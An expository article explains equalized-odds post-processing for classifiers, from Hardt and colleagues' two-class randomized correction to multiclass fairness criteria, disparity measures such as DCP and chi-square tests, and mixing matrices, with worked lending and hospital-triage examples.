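# Equalized-odds post-processing for classifiers with more than two classes

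## What is equalized odds, and how is a two-class model corrected to satisfy it?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the statistical models that predict which class a person or object belongs to, such as borrowers who will repay a loan. A classifier meets the criterion when it makes each kind of error equally often in every protected group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and a way to enforce it by adjusting a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. The method was developed for yes-or-no predictions, and the methods for three or more classes build on that case.

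In a yes-or-no problem, one class is positive (the borrower repays) and the other is negative (the borrower defaults). Each person has a predicted label and a true label, which the lender learns only later. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier predicts to be positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom it predicts to be positive. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives the false negative rate and the true negative rate, respectively. For example, a classifier that identifies 80% of the borrowers who repay misses the other 20%. Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly.

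Protected groups are categories in which people have suffered unjustified and systematic disadvantage. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the categories United States law recognises include race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. Removing group membership from the data does little to protect anyone, because many features that are each weakly related to it together reveal it. For example, a person's whole browsing history is much better evidence of their sex than a visit to one website. Fairness criteria such as equalized odds therefore compare what happens to each group.

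Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted label and G for the group. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as independence of Ŷ and G given Y: among people with the same true label, knowing the group tells an observer nothing about the prediction. With two classes and two groups, A and B, that comes to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

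The upper line equates the true positive rates across groups, and the lower line equates the false positive rates. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper, keeps only the upper line, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. Demographic parity disregards the true label and requires the classifier to predict the positive class at the same rate in every group. A perfect classifier violates it when the groups repay at different rates.

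A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but an imperfect one seldom does without correction. When the share of positives differs between groups, the best available predictor will generally have different error rates in each, and equalizing them leaves some group with worse predictions than it could have had. Critics ask how that can be fair. One reply in *Classification* is that unequal error rates distribute the harm of misclassification unequally, and more of it may fall on groups that are already disadvantaged. The criterion also depends on a sound target, because equal error rates do no good if the recorded outcomes they are measured against reflect injustice.

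### Changing outputs or changing training

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, sort methods for achieving equal error rates by what they alter: the training data, the learner's objective or architecture, or the predictions of a finished model. Training-time methods can in principle reach the best results because they build the fairness criterion into the classifier's optimisation. But they need the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and many work only for particular kinds of model.

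Post-processing, which corrects a finished model's outputs, works on any model. It is sometimes the only choice, for instance when a hospital has bought a model it cannot retrain. A common objection is that it openly uses group membership, treating the same prediction differently in different groups. Hardt and colleagues' version is also attribute-aware, meaning that whoever makes the decision must know the person's group when making it.

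### When the model gives only a label

Suppose the base classifier, the trained model whose outputs need correcting, gives a bare yes or no. The correction then has only two things to work with, the predicted label and the group. Hardt and colleagues add a biased coin. For each group they choose p₁, the probability that a person whom the base classifier predicts to be positive stays positive, and p₀, the probability that a person whom it predicts to be negative becomes positive. If the group's true positive rate is t and its false positive rate is f, the corrected rates are:

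t′ = p₁t + p₀(1 − t)

f′ = p₁f + p₀(1 − f)

On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, each group is a point (f, t). Keeping every label leaves the group at (f, t), flipping every label moves it to (1 − f, 1 − t), predicting "no" for everybody moves it to (0, 0), and predicting "yes" for everybody moves it to (1, 1). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the designer can reach every point inside it and none outside by varying p₁ and p₀ between 0 and 1.

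Each group has its own parallelogram, and equalized odds requires all groups to sit at the same point, so only points in the overlap qualify. The overlap is never empty. Every parallelogram contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the classifier ignores its input and predicts "yes" with a fixed probability. Those are trivial solutions, fair and useless. To find something better the designer puts a price on each kind of error and looks for the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost:

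cost = (price of a false positive) × P(Y = 0) × f′ + (price of a false negative) × P(Y = 1) × (1 − t′)

Since f′ and t′ are weighted sums of the probabilities p₁ and p₀, so is the cost, apart from a constant. The task is therefore a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. With two groups, it has four unknowns, p₁ and p₀ for each group, all between 0 and 1, and two equations that set the groups' rates equal. Each further group adds two unknowns and two equations. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) write out the two-group program in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*. The only data required are the frequencies of each combination of true label, predicted label and group, which are eight numbers for two groups. Hardt and colleagues treat these frequencies as known exactly, reasoning that a reasonably balanced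 sample estimates them well.

An example shows what the coin does to people. Group A has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Group B has 0.6 and 0.3. Half of each group is truly positive, and both kinds of error cost the same. B's parallelogram lies wholly inside A's, and its best point is B's own position, so the program leaves B alone and moves A. The solution for A is p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.2:

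t′ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

f′ = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.30

A now has the same rates as B. Its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65, while B's stays at 0.65. Among 1,000 members of A, the correction changes the base classifier's decision for 250, with 150 going from "yes" to "no" and 100 from "no" to "yes". Of these changes, 200 introduce an error and 50 fix one.

The weights given to the two kinds of error matter as much as the error rates. If a false positive were weighted more than twice as heavily as a false negative in this example, the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss would be (0, 0), and the optimal fair classifier would refuse everyone. If a false negative were weighted more than 1.75 times as heavily as a false positive, the classifier would accept everyone. If a false positive were weighted exactly twice as heavily as a false negative, every point on the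 edge between (0, 0) and B's position would have the same expected loss. Awasthi and colleagues caution that the program need not have a unique solution, and this is an example.

That A could copy B was no accident of the figures. Let group A be at least as accurate as B on both classes, so that t(A) ≥ t(B) and f(A) ≤ f(B), and let B beat chance, meaning t(B) > f(B). Awasthi and colleagues regard beating chance as close to a minimal requirement for a useful classifier. Copying means finding p₁ and p₀ that give A the rates t(B) and f(B). Subtracting the equation for f′ from the one for t′ shows that the gap between the two probabilities must be:

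p₁ − p₀ = d, where d = (t(B) − f(B)) / (t(A) − f(A))

The numerator is positive because B beats chance, and the denominator is at least as large because A is at least as good on both counts, so d lies above 0 and no higher than 1. Putting d back into the equations gives:

p₀ = f(B) − d × f(A), which is at least f(B) − f(A) and so not negative

p₁ = t(B) + d × (1 − t(A)), which is at most t(B) + 1 − t(A) and so not above 1

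Since p₁ exceeds p₀, both are valid probabilities. In the example, d = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which gives the 0.2 and 0.7 used above. Jiang and Dobriban use a formula that describes the same rule in another way to reach a chosen pair of rates. For half of group A, the rule replaces the prediction with a coin toss that comes up "yes" 40% of the time; for the other half, it keeps the prediction. A positive prediction then stays positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a negative one becomes positive with probability 0.2.

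If B were worse than chance, A might be unable to copy it. Suppose B had a true positive rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.9, against A's 0.8 and 0.2. Flipping B's labels would give it rates of 0.9 and 0.1, better than A on both counts, so B could copy A, but A could not copy B with or without the flip. More often, neither group is better on both counts. Suppose A has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.6, while B has 0.4 and 0.8, again with half of each group positive. Both have an accuracy of 0.70, and neither point lies in the other group's parallelogram. The best common point is where two edges cross, at a false positive rate of one third and a true positive rate of two thirds. The program reaches it by changing one in six of A's negative predictions to positive and one in six of B's positive predictions to negative, which lowers accuracy to about 0.67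 in both groups.

### When the model gives a score

Many models produce a number, such as a credit score, which is turned into a decision by choosing a threshold. A score carries more information than a label, so a correction that uses the score can do better than one that uses only the label. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that using a single threshold for everyone generally violates group fairness criteria. However, a single threshold is enough for equalized odds if the scores already satisfy it, meaning that people with the same true label have the same distribution of scores in every group.

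When they do not, Hardt and colleagues give each group its own threshold. Lowering a group's threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces its ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the same graph as before. Each point on the curve gives the pair of rates for one threshold. Two groups can have equal rates under fixed thresholds only where their curves meet, and apart from the two useless endpoints they may never meet. The method therefore again allows randomization, this time between thresholds. If a lender applies one threshold with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, the resulting rates lie on the straight line between the two points. Filling in all such lines gives the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. This hull replaces the parallelogram as the set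 of rates the method can achieve for a group.

The designer then intersects the groups' hulls, finds the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss, and, for each group, finds a threshold or a random mixture of two that reaches this point. Under a mixture, people above the higher threshold always get a "yes", people below the lower one always get a "no", and those in between get a random decision. Equal opportunity needs no randomization, because the groups' curves can share a true positive rate without touching. It is harder to determine whether equalized odds can also be satisfied without randomization.

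At any given false positive rate, the best attainable true positive rate is the lowest maximum that any group's hull allows. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit because a lender can improve the corrected classifier only by predicting better for the group it currently predicts worst. This moves the burden of poor prediction from the people in that group to the lender, which can improve the predictions. The lender has a real incentive to do so, but until it does, the correction makes predictions worse for the better-served group.

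Fairlearn, a software library for measuring and reducing unfairness, includes this method. Its documentation applies it to a model that predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients, with race as the protected attribute. The curve for Asian patients lies above the others, so the software moves that group towards the diagonal by ignoring the score in 44.5% of cases and predicting readmission with probability 0.511 instead. An Asian patient with the lowest score therefore still has about a 23% chance of a readmission prediction, and one with the highest score has only about a 78% chance. For white patients, the software ignores the score in 7% of cases. Fairlearn's developers warn that this is what philosophers call levelling down, that such random decisions are unacceptable in some settings, and that separate rules for each group may count as disparate treatment in American law or direct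 discrimination in European law.

### What the correction costs

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for Asian, white, Hispanic and black Americans. The positive class was people who did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of being in that class, and computed what share of the maximum profit it would keep under each rule.

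| Lending rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind threshold | The score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Overall approval rate | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict best for white borrowers, and equalized odds doesn't let the lender use that advantage. These figures are illustrative. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account, which is much more common than default on one new loan, partly because it brings out the difference between their two criteria.

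Requiring only approximate equality can reduce accuracy far less than requiring exact equality. Jiang and Dobriban tested several corrections on two standard datasets. One was a linear-programming method by Xian and Zhao, which they set to allow a difference of at most 0.05 between groups. With this method, accuracy on COMPAS, which concerns the risk that criminal defendants reoffend, fell from 0.68 to 0.67, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.27 to 0.09. On ACSIncome, American census data with five groups, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.78 and the gap from 0.24 to 0.06. Both remaining gaps, measured on fresh data, are somewhat wider than the 0.05 limit.

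A base score is ideal if it equals the true probability of a positive label given everything known about the person, including the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that some correction of an ideal score is as good as any equalized-odds classifier built from the same information, including one made by changing the training. With a learned score, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the learned and ideal scores. This distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, groups and true labels, between the shares of people whom the two scores put above the threshold.

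Experiments also support this. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations on tabular data and found that correcting the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested, at every trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They argue that earlier comparisons went wrong because they gave rival methods different base models or held them to different tolerances.

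A corrected classifier can still be a poor one, and Hardt and colleagues advise using the correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option. They also do not treat equalized odds as proof of fairness, because the criterion depends only on how often each combination of prediction, label and group occurs. They construct two cases in which all these frequencies match, but the best score uses group membership directly in one case and only something like wealth, which differs between the groups and actually determines repayment, in the other. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but no criterion based only on these frequencies can distinguish them.

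### Why two numbers per group are enough

The analysis above fits on a two-dimensional graph because a two-class model has only two free error rates per group. A group's confusion matrix gives the probability of each predicted class given each true class. With two classes it has four entries, but the entries for each true class sum to one, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate determine the whole matrix. The correction needs only one probability for each predicted label, the probability of switching it, because there is only one other label to switch to.

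With three classes, the table has nine entries, six of them free. For example, a hospital model might sort patients into urgent, routine and discharge. Even if we know that it recognises 80% of urgent cases in each of two groups, we don't know whether it sends the other 20% to the routine queue or home, and the difference matters a great deal. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) gives a general form of equalized odds that requires an equality for each combination of group, predicted class and true class. For two groups, the paper writes these equalities as 16 inequalities with two classes and 36 with three, some of them redundant. With three classes, it is also not enough to say that a label should be flipped, because a patient no longer marked urgent could be marked either routine or discharge.

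## Which error rates must match when there are three or more classes?

Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds works for any number of classes. With two classes, it requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. The natural ways of extending those rates to three classes give different criteria, and a classifier can satisfy one while badly violating another.

Let P(i | j, a) be the probability that the classifier predicts class i for a member of group a whose true class is j. In the group confusion matrix of group a, this is the entry in row i and column j, and each column sums to one. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, define several criteria on this matrix. Term-by-term equalized odds requires the whole matrix to be the same in every group:

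P(i | j, a) = P(i | j, b) for all classes i and j and all groups a and b

Multiclass equal opportunity covers only the diagonal, the rate of correct prediction for each true class:

P(j | j, a) = P(j | j, b) for every class j

Classwise equalized odds requires the same equal diagonal and adds a false positive rate for each class. This rate is "one-vs-rest", meaning that it treats class c as positive and lumps all the other classes together as negative:

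P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c, a) = P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c, b) for every class c

Putzel and Lee call this added rate the false detection rate and give two formulas for it. The formula in their main text gives the share of misclassified people who are assigned to each class. The formula in their appendix is the one above, which is calculated over everyone who does not belong to class c. They use only the appendix version in their optimisation, and only that version reduces to the ordinary false positive rate when there are two classes.

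With two classes, all three criteria are the same, because if the diagonal is equal across groups, the rest of the matrix must be too. The name "equal opportunity" is therefore misleading. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity concerns only the positive class, whereas the multiclass version concerns every class and, for two classes, is equivalent to full equalized odds. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call the diagonal condition "diagonal equality" and note that earlier papers called it equal opportunity, overall accuracy or equalized odds.

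### How many equalities each criterion imposes

Let C be the number of classes and G the number of groups. Each of the C columns of a group's confusion matrix has C − 1 free entries. Making G matrices equal takes G − 1 comparisons, so term-by-term equalized odds imposes C(C − 1)(G − 1) independent equalities. Multiclass equal opportunity imposes C(G − 1). The table gives the counts for two groups and includes demographic parity, which requires only that each class make up the same share of predictions in every group.

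| Criterion | 2 classes | 3 classes | 28 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term equalized odds | 2 | 6 | 756 |
| Classwise equalized odds | 2 | 5 or 6 | 55 or 56 |
| Multiclass equal opportunity | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 2 | 27 |

For classwise equalized odds with three or more classes, the higher number applies when the groups differ in their mix of true classes.

The number of equalities grows with the number of groups, which rises quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Two values for sex and five for race make ten groups, and matching the full matrix across them requires 54 equalities when there are three classes. Auditors still have a good reason to combine attributes. Grazioso and colleagues cite the problem of "fairness gerrymandering", in which a classifier looks fair by sex and by race separately but treats Black women much worse than anyone else.

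### An example in which the criteria disagree

A hospital model classifies patients as urgent, soon or routine. The table shows, for groups A and B, the percentage of patients in each true class who receive each decision.

| Model's decision | Truly urgent, A | Truly urgent, B | Truly soon, A | Truly soon, B | Truly routine, A | Truly routine, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 70 | 70 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
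| Soon | 20 | 5 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 25 |
| Routine | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 70 | 70 |

The model correctly classifies 70% of patients in every true class in both groups, so multiclass equal opportunity holds. Term-by-term equalized odds fails because, out of 1,000 truly urgent patients in each group, the model puts 100 from group A and 250 from group B in the routine queue.

Classwise equalized odds can hold here too. Suppose each true class contains a third of the patients in both groups. The false positive rate for "routine" is the average of 10% and 25% in group A, and of 25% and 10% in group B, so it is 17.5% in both. The rates for "soon" and "urgent" also match, at 15% and 12.5%. Group B has more urgent patients in the routine queue but fewer "soon" patients there, and the two differences cancel. Putzel and Lee acknowledge that the classwise version permits trading one error for another in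 this way.

Equal overall accuracy is an even weaker requirement. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a lender with two male and two female applicants, where one man and one woman would repay. A classifier that approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for each sex, so it meets this requirement.

### Should every kind of error have to match?

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, argue for matching the full matrix by rejecting two weaker extensions that also agree with the two-class definition. One equates, for every true class, only the rate at which the classifier predicts a single chosen class. With two classes, it makes no difference which class is chosen. With more, the choice gives one class a special status, even though the definition of equalized odds does not assume that any label is preferable.

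They also reject the other extension, the equal diagonal, because it treats all wrong predictions as having the same effect on the person, which is untrue of medical diagnoses. The same three researchers later gave a sharper example in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025). If a model mistakes a heart attack for an anxiety attack, the patient may be denied care, but if it mistakes the heart attack for a stroke, care may only be delayed. Two groups with equal rates of correct diagnosis can therefore be harmed unequally if one suffers more of the worse mistake.

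Putzel and Lee think the answer depends on the application. They favour the full matrix for a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend within one, two or three years, or never, because predicting three years for somebody who reoffends after one is a much worse error than predicting three for somebody who reoffends after two. They accept the equal diagonal for a college that sorts admitted applicants into an honors program, admission with a scholarship and ordinary admission. They reason that unequal rates of false detection may not be critical there, since all the outcomes are good.

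The college example is less convincing than it looks. An applicant who merits a scholarship but gets ordinary admission has lost money and gained nothing, while one who gets the honors program instead has gained something else. If errors mostly lead to ordinary admission in one group and to the honors program in another, the college has not treated the groups alike, even though it has admitted everybody. The test is whether the wrong outcomes affect the person differently, and even good outcomes can differ a great deal in their effects.

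Sabato and colleagues' 2022 paper offers a middle course, in which the designer declares some wrong predictions equivalent, separately for each true class, before comparing groups. In vote prediction, it may not matter which of two similar parties the model wrongly names. In the triage example, a hospital might decide that "urgent" and "soon" are equivalent errors for a truly routine patient, because both get the patient seen earlier than necessary. That leaves five equalities instead of six. Merging all the errors within each true class gives multiclass equal opportunity, and merging none gives the full matrix. Merging selected errors seems the better way to relax the criterion, because the designer has to say which errors are interchangeable and for whom.

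Grazioso and colleagues define another relaxation, "off-diagonal equality", which requires only the error rates to match across groups. Because each column sums to one, groups with identical error rates also have identical rates of correct prediction. Meeting this condition exactly is therefore the same as meeting term-by-term equalized odds. The two differ only as measures of how far a classifier is from exact equality.

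### Is classwise equalized odds a weaker criterion?

Neither criterion implies the other, although Putzel and Lee present the classwise version as a looser alternative to term-by-term equality of the matrix. The triage example satisfies the classwise criterion and violates the term-by-term one, but a classifier can also satisfy the term-by-term criterion and violate the classwise one.

Suppose two groups have identical confusion matrices. In both, the classifier wrongly predicts class 1 for 40% of people in class 2 and 10% of people in class 3. Among the people outside class 1, class 2 makes up 80% in one group and 20% in the other. The one-vs-rest false positive rates for class 1 are:

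0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

The classifier treats people with the same true class identically whichever group they belong to, but it still fails the classwise test by 18 percentage points. It fails only because the mix of true classes in "the rest" differs between groups. With two classes, the rest is a single class, so this problem never arises. If the groups contain the true classes in the same proportions, equal matrices guarantee equal one-vs-rest rates, and only then is the classwise criterion a true relaxation.

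When the proportions differ, the classwise criterion also restricts the classifier in a way that has little to do with fairness. Let t(c) be the true positive rate for class c and f(c) its one-vs-rest false positive rate, both now the same in groups A and B. Let s(c, A) be the share of group A whose true class is c. The share of group A for whom the classifier predicts class c is then

s(c, A) × t(c) + (1 − s(c, A)) × f(c)

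and these shares must add up to one over all classes. The same holds for group B. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a condition on the rates themselves:

Σ over c of [s(c, A) − s(c, B)] × [t(c) − f(c)] = 0

The condition always holds for two classes, because t(c) − f(c) is the same for both, but it usually fails for three. Suppose group A has more people in class 1 than group B, correspondingly fewer in class 2 and the same share in class 3. The condition then requires t(1) − f(1) to equal t(2) − f(2), so the classifier has to separate class 1 from the rest exactly as well as it separates class 2 from the rest. This applies whether the groups' shares differ by 30 percentage points or by one. In Putzel and Lee's simulations with three groups, the classwise version lost more accuracy than the full matrix did, which is consistent with this.

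Term-by-term and classwise equalized odds do not imply each other in general, but each implies multiclass equal opportunity. Perfect classifiers satisfy all three criteria, and so do trivial ones that ignore their input.

With two classes, no classifier whose predictions carry any information about the true label can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity when the groups have different shares of positives. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more classes the two criteria can hold together, though only under strict conditions. Under term-by-term equalized odds, the groups share one confusion matrix, and multiplying it by a group's vector of class shares gives that group's shares of predictions. These shares match across groups if multiplying the matrix by the difference between the groups' class shares gives zero. A triage model that treats "soon" and "routine" patients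 alike would meet this condition for two groups with the same share of urgent patients but different splits between soon and routine. Grazioso and colleagues consider such a coincidence exceedingly rare in practice.

### Putting a number on the disparity

Few real classifiers meet any of these criteria exactly, so auditors need to measure how far off they are. The simplest approach is to subtract one group's matrix from another's and summarise the differences. In the triage example, six of the nine entries differ by 0.15 and the other three are equal. The maximum gap is 0.15, the mean gap is 0.10 and the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared difference) is about 0.12.

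The maximum, root-mean-square and mean gaps can differ more as the number of classes grows. Suppose two groups have identical confusion matrices for 28 classes, except that for one true class the classifier moves 30% of one group's members from one wrong prediction to another. Only two of the 784 entries differ. The maximum gap is 0.30 and the root-mean-square gap is about 0.015, but the mean gap is less than 0.001, so someone who saw only the mean could conclude that the classifier was fair.

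Grazioso and colleagues measure disparity by the maximum over all entries and all pairs of groups, which they justify by John Rawls's principle that a system should be judged by how it treats the worst-off. Putzel and Lee average the entries and, in their trade-off plots, report the pair of groups with the largest average, though they add that a maximum of maxima would also be sensible. Very similar classifiers may therefore have a disparity of 0.07 in one paper and 0.33 in the other.

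Ratios are an alternative to differences. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, describe a version by Alghamdi and colleagues, which sets a tolerance α on how far each group's rate may depart, in proportion, from the rate in the whole population:

| P(i | j, a) / P(i | j) − 1 | ≤ α

The choice between differences and ratios matters most for rare predictions. If a model wrongly predicts a disease for 1% of healthy people in one group and 3% in another, the difference is only 0.02, but one rate is three times the other. Sabato and colleagues (2022) object that differences are close to zero for rare labels whatever the classifier does, and that ratios can grow without limit when a rate is close to zero. Dentcheva and Tian note that summaries using only the groups with the lowest and highest rates, such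 as the smallest true positive rate divided by the largest, ignore every group in between.

None of these numbers accounts for chance. Dentcheva and Tian give the example of a ratio of 0.85 between two groups' true positive rates, which could be a serious violation in a sample of 10,000 people but entirely consistent with a fair classifier in a sample of 50. The maximum gap is especially sensitive to chance because it is the most extreme entry, and such entries tend to occur where there are the fewest people.

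Their remedy is a standard statistical test, Pearson's chi-square test of homogeneity, carried out once for each true class. The auditor counts how many people of that class in each group received each prediction, and works out the counts to expect if group made no difference:

expected count = (number who received this prediction × number in this group) / total

The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells, and a large value is evidence of unfairness. Each test has (C − 1)(G − 1) degrees of freedom, so the C tests together have C(C − 1)(G − 1), which is the number of equalities in the full matrix. The auditor divides the significance level by C to account for running C tests.

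With 100 truly urgent patients in each group, the percentages in the triage table give a statistic of 15.4 and a p-value of about 0.0004. This is far below the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so the classifier fails. With 40 patients in each group, the same percentages give a p-value of about 0.046, and the classifier passes. Dentcheva and Tian would declare a classifier fair if it passes every test, but this goes too far because almost any classifier will pass when the sample is small.

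### The share of people treated differently

In a 2025 ICML paper, Sabato and colleagues measure unfairness as a fraction of the population. Their measure, Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP), extends one that Sabato and Yom-Tov introduced for two classes in 2020.

The idea is to look for a common baseline, a single confusion matrix that describes how the classifier treats as many people as possible in every group. For each group and true class, a share 1 − η of people receive predictions according to the baseline, and the remaining share η receive predictions according to some pattern peculiar to their group. If b(i | j) is the baseline probability of predicting class i for true class j, the smallest share that can account for the group's actual rates is:

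η(j, a) = 1 − the lowest value, over predicted classes i, of P(i | j, a) / b(i | j)

DCP is the population average of η, minimized over the choice of baseline. It is zero exactly when term-by-term equalized odds holds.

In the triage example, with groups of equal size, the best baseline labels about 82% of truly urgent patients "urgent", 6% "soon" and 12% "routine". In each group, 85% of these patients follow that distribution. The other 15% are all labeled "soon" in group A and "routine" in group B. The share is also 15% for the other true classes, so the DCP is 0.15, meaning that the model treats 15% of patients differently from the common baseline.

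The DCP is easier to explain to a hospital board than a root-mean-square gap, and it keeps its meaning for any number of classes and groups. Declaring some errors equivalent can never raise it. But because it is a fraction of the whole population, it can understate unequal treatment in small classes and groups. A true class that contains 1% of people can add at most one percentage point to the DCP, however unequally the classifier treats its members. The DCP also cannot exceed the share of people outside the largest group, because the baseline can copy that group. Sabato and colleagues criticize differences for discounting rare labels, but their own measure discounts rare true classes. An auditor worried about a small minority should check η for that minority as well as the total.

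DCP is also hard to calculate. There is an efficient exact method for two classes, but none is known for more, so Sabato and colleagues compute a lower bound from a formula and an upper bound by a numerical search. They tested both on models trained on US census data to predict attributes with three to ten values, with the state where a person works as the protected attribute. In most cases the two bounds were close. The largest gap was for a decision tree predicting an attribute with eight values, where the upper bound was 2.85 times the lower one, placing the DCP between 8.3% and 23.6%. The DCP is never larger than the error rate, because a perfect classifier can always serve as the baseline. This tree's error rate was 22.6%, so its upper bound can be lowered to that figure.

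The other main test used about 3.8 million American births from 2017 and models that predict which of five types of labor a birth will involve. The results suggest that a classifier can be inaccurate without being very unequal. A decision tree was wrong in 30.8% of cases, but its DCP was between 0.65% and 1.12% for the mother's race and between 1.91% and 2.08% for the type of birth attendant.

An outside auditor often has no confusion matrices, only how often each class truly occurs and how often the model predicts it in each group. Sabato and colleagues search for the lowest DCP compatible with these totals. A high result is evidence against the model, but a low one is only weak evidence in its favour. For the birth model and the question of who paid for the care, the search returned 0.05%, while the DCP calculated from the confusion matrices was at least 1.74%. They also applied the method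 to British general elections from 1918 to 2019, treating "everybody votes as they did last time" as a classifier and region as the protected attribute. The lowest compatible DCP differed clearly between periods and spiked at the October 1974 election.

### Scoring one class at a time

Much auditing software handles only yes-or-no predictions, so auditors often score a multiclass model one class at a time, treating all the other classes as one. Grazioso and colleagues measured how this affects the result. They trained random forests, a common type of model for tabular data, on two datasets and averaged the scores over ten test splits. One was Adult, an income dataset that they divided into three classes by income and education because few real multiclass datasets exist for this purpose. The other records whether students dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, and they grouped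 these students by the combination of gender and international status.

For each dataset, they computed the maximum equalized-odds gap over the full matrix, which they call the native score. They then recomputed the gap after reducing the same model's predictions to one class against the rest, and again for separate binary models trained for each class.

| Dataset and class singled out | Native gap | Same model, one-vs-rest | Separate yes-or-no model |
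|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: low income, low education | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Adult: low income, high education | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.336 |
| Adult: high income | 0.334 | 0.178 | 0.156 |
| Students: dropout | 0.614 | 0.431 | 0.326 |
| Students: enrolled | 0.614 | 0.446 | 0.557 |
| Students: graduate | 0.614 | 0.398 | 0.479 |

An auditor who checked only the low-income, low-education class in Adult would thus report a gap of 0.09 between men and women for a model whose largest gap is 0.33. The triage example shows how this happens, since all of its one-vs-rest gaps are zero even though six entries of the matrix differ by 0.15.

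Some of the shortfall, however, follows from how the scores are defined. The native score is the largest of nine differences, while a one-vs-rest score uses only a correct-prediction rate and one pooled error rate. If an auditor computed the one-vs-rest score for all three classes and reported the largest, it would equal the native score on Adult. On the student data, it would be about 0.45 instead of 0.61, still a substantial understatement. Combining gender with international status also produces small groups, so part of the 0.61 may be noise that comes from taking the maximum.

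One-vs-rest scoring can also overstate a gap. It would give a gap of 0.18 for the classifier described earlier, where the groups have identical matrices but different class mixes. In the student data, the gap in overall accuracy between groups was 0.40 for the yes-or-no "enrolled" model and 0.24 for the multiclass model. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that auditors should score a multiclass model on all of its classes. They add that European law does not currently require this, because the AI Act requires an examination for bias but does not specify the classes or the measure.

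## How can predicted labels be remixed so that the groups' errors match?

Hardt and colleagues randomly keep or flip each predicted label, with a set probability of flipping. With three or more classes, a label can change into several others, so the method needs a probability for each class the label could end up as, including its current one. Putzel and Lee use linear programming to choose these probabilities for each combination of group and predicted label. As in the two-class case, their method needs only each person's predicted label, true label and group, not the model's features, scores or internal parameters.

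Each group has its own mixing matrix, P. The entry in row i and column k is the probability that a person whom the base classifier puts in class k ends up in class i. Each column sums to one because everyone put in class k must end up in some class. If a triage model's classes are urgent, soon and routine, a first column of (0.9, 0.1, 0) keeps 90% of "urgent" predictions and changes the other 10% to "soon". A matrix with ones on the diagonal leaves every prediction unchanged. With two classes, the columns are (p₁, 1 − p₁) and (p₀, 1 − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the two probabilities in Hardt and colleagues' method.

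### From the old confusion matrix to the new one

Let Z be the base classifier's confusion matrix for one group, and W the corrected classifier's. Because P now stands for the mixing matrix, Pr stands for probability:

Z(k, j) = Pr(predicted class k | true class j)

W(i, j) = Pr(final class i | true class j)

A person whose true class is j can reach final class i by way of any predicted class k. Adding up the routes gives:

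W(i, j) = Σ over k of Pr(final i | predicted k, true j) × Pr(predicted k | true j)

The second factor is Z(k, j). The first appears to depend on the true class, but everyone in the group with predicted class k gets the same die, so it is just P(i, k). Therefore:

W(i, j) = Σ over k of P(i, k) × Z(k, j), or in matrix form W = PZ

In the earlier two-class example, multiplying group A's confusion matrix by its mixing matrix in this way gives group B's error rates.

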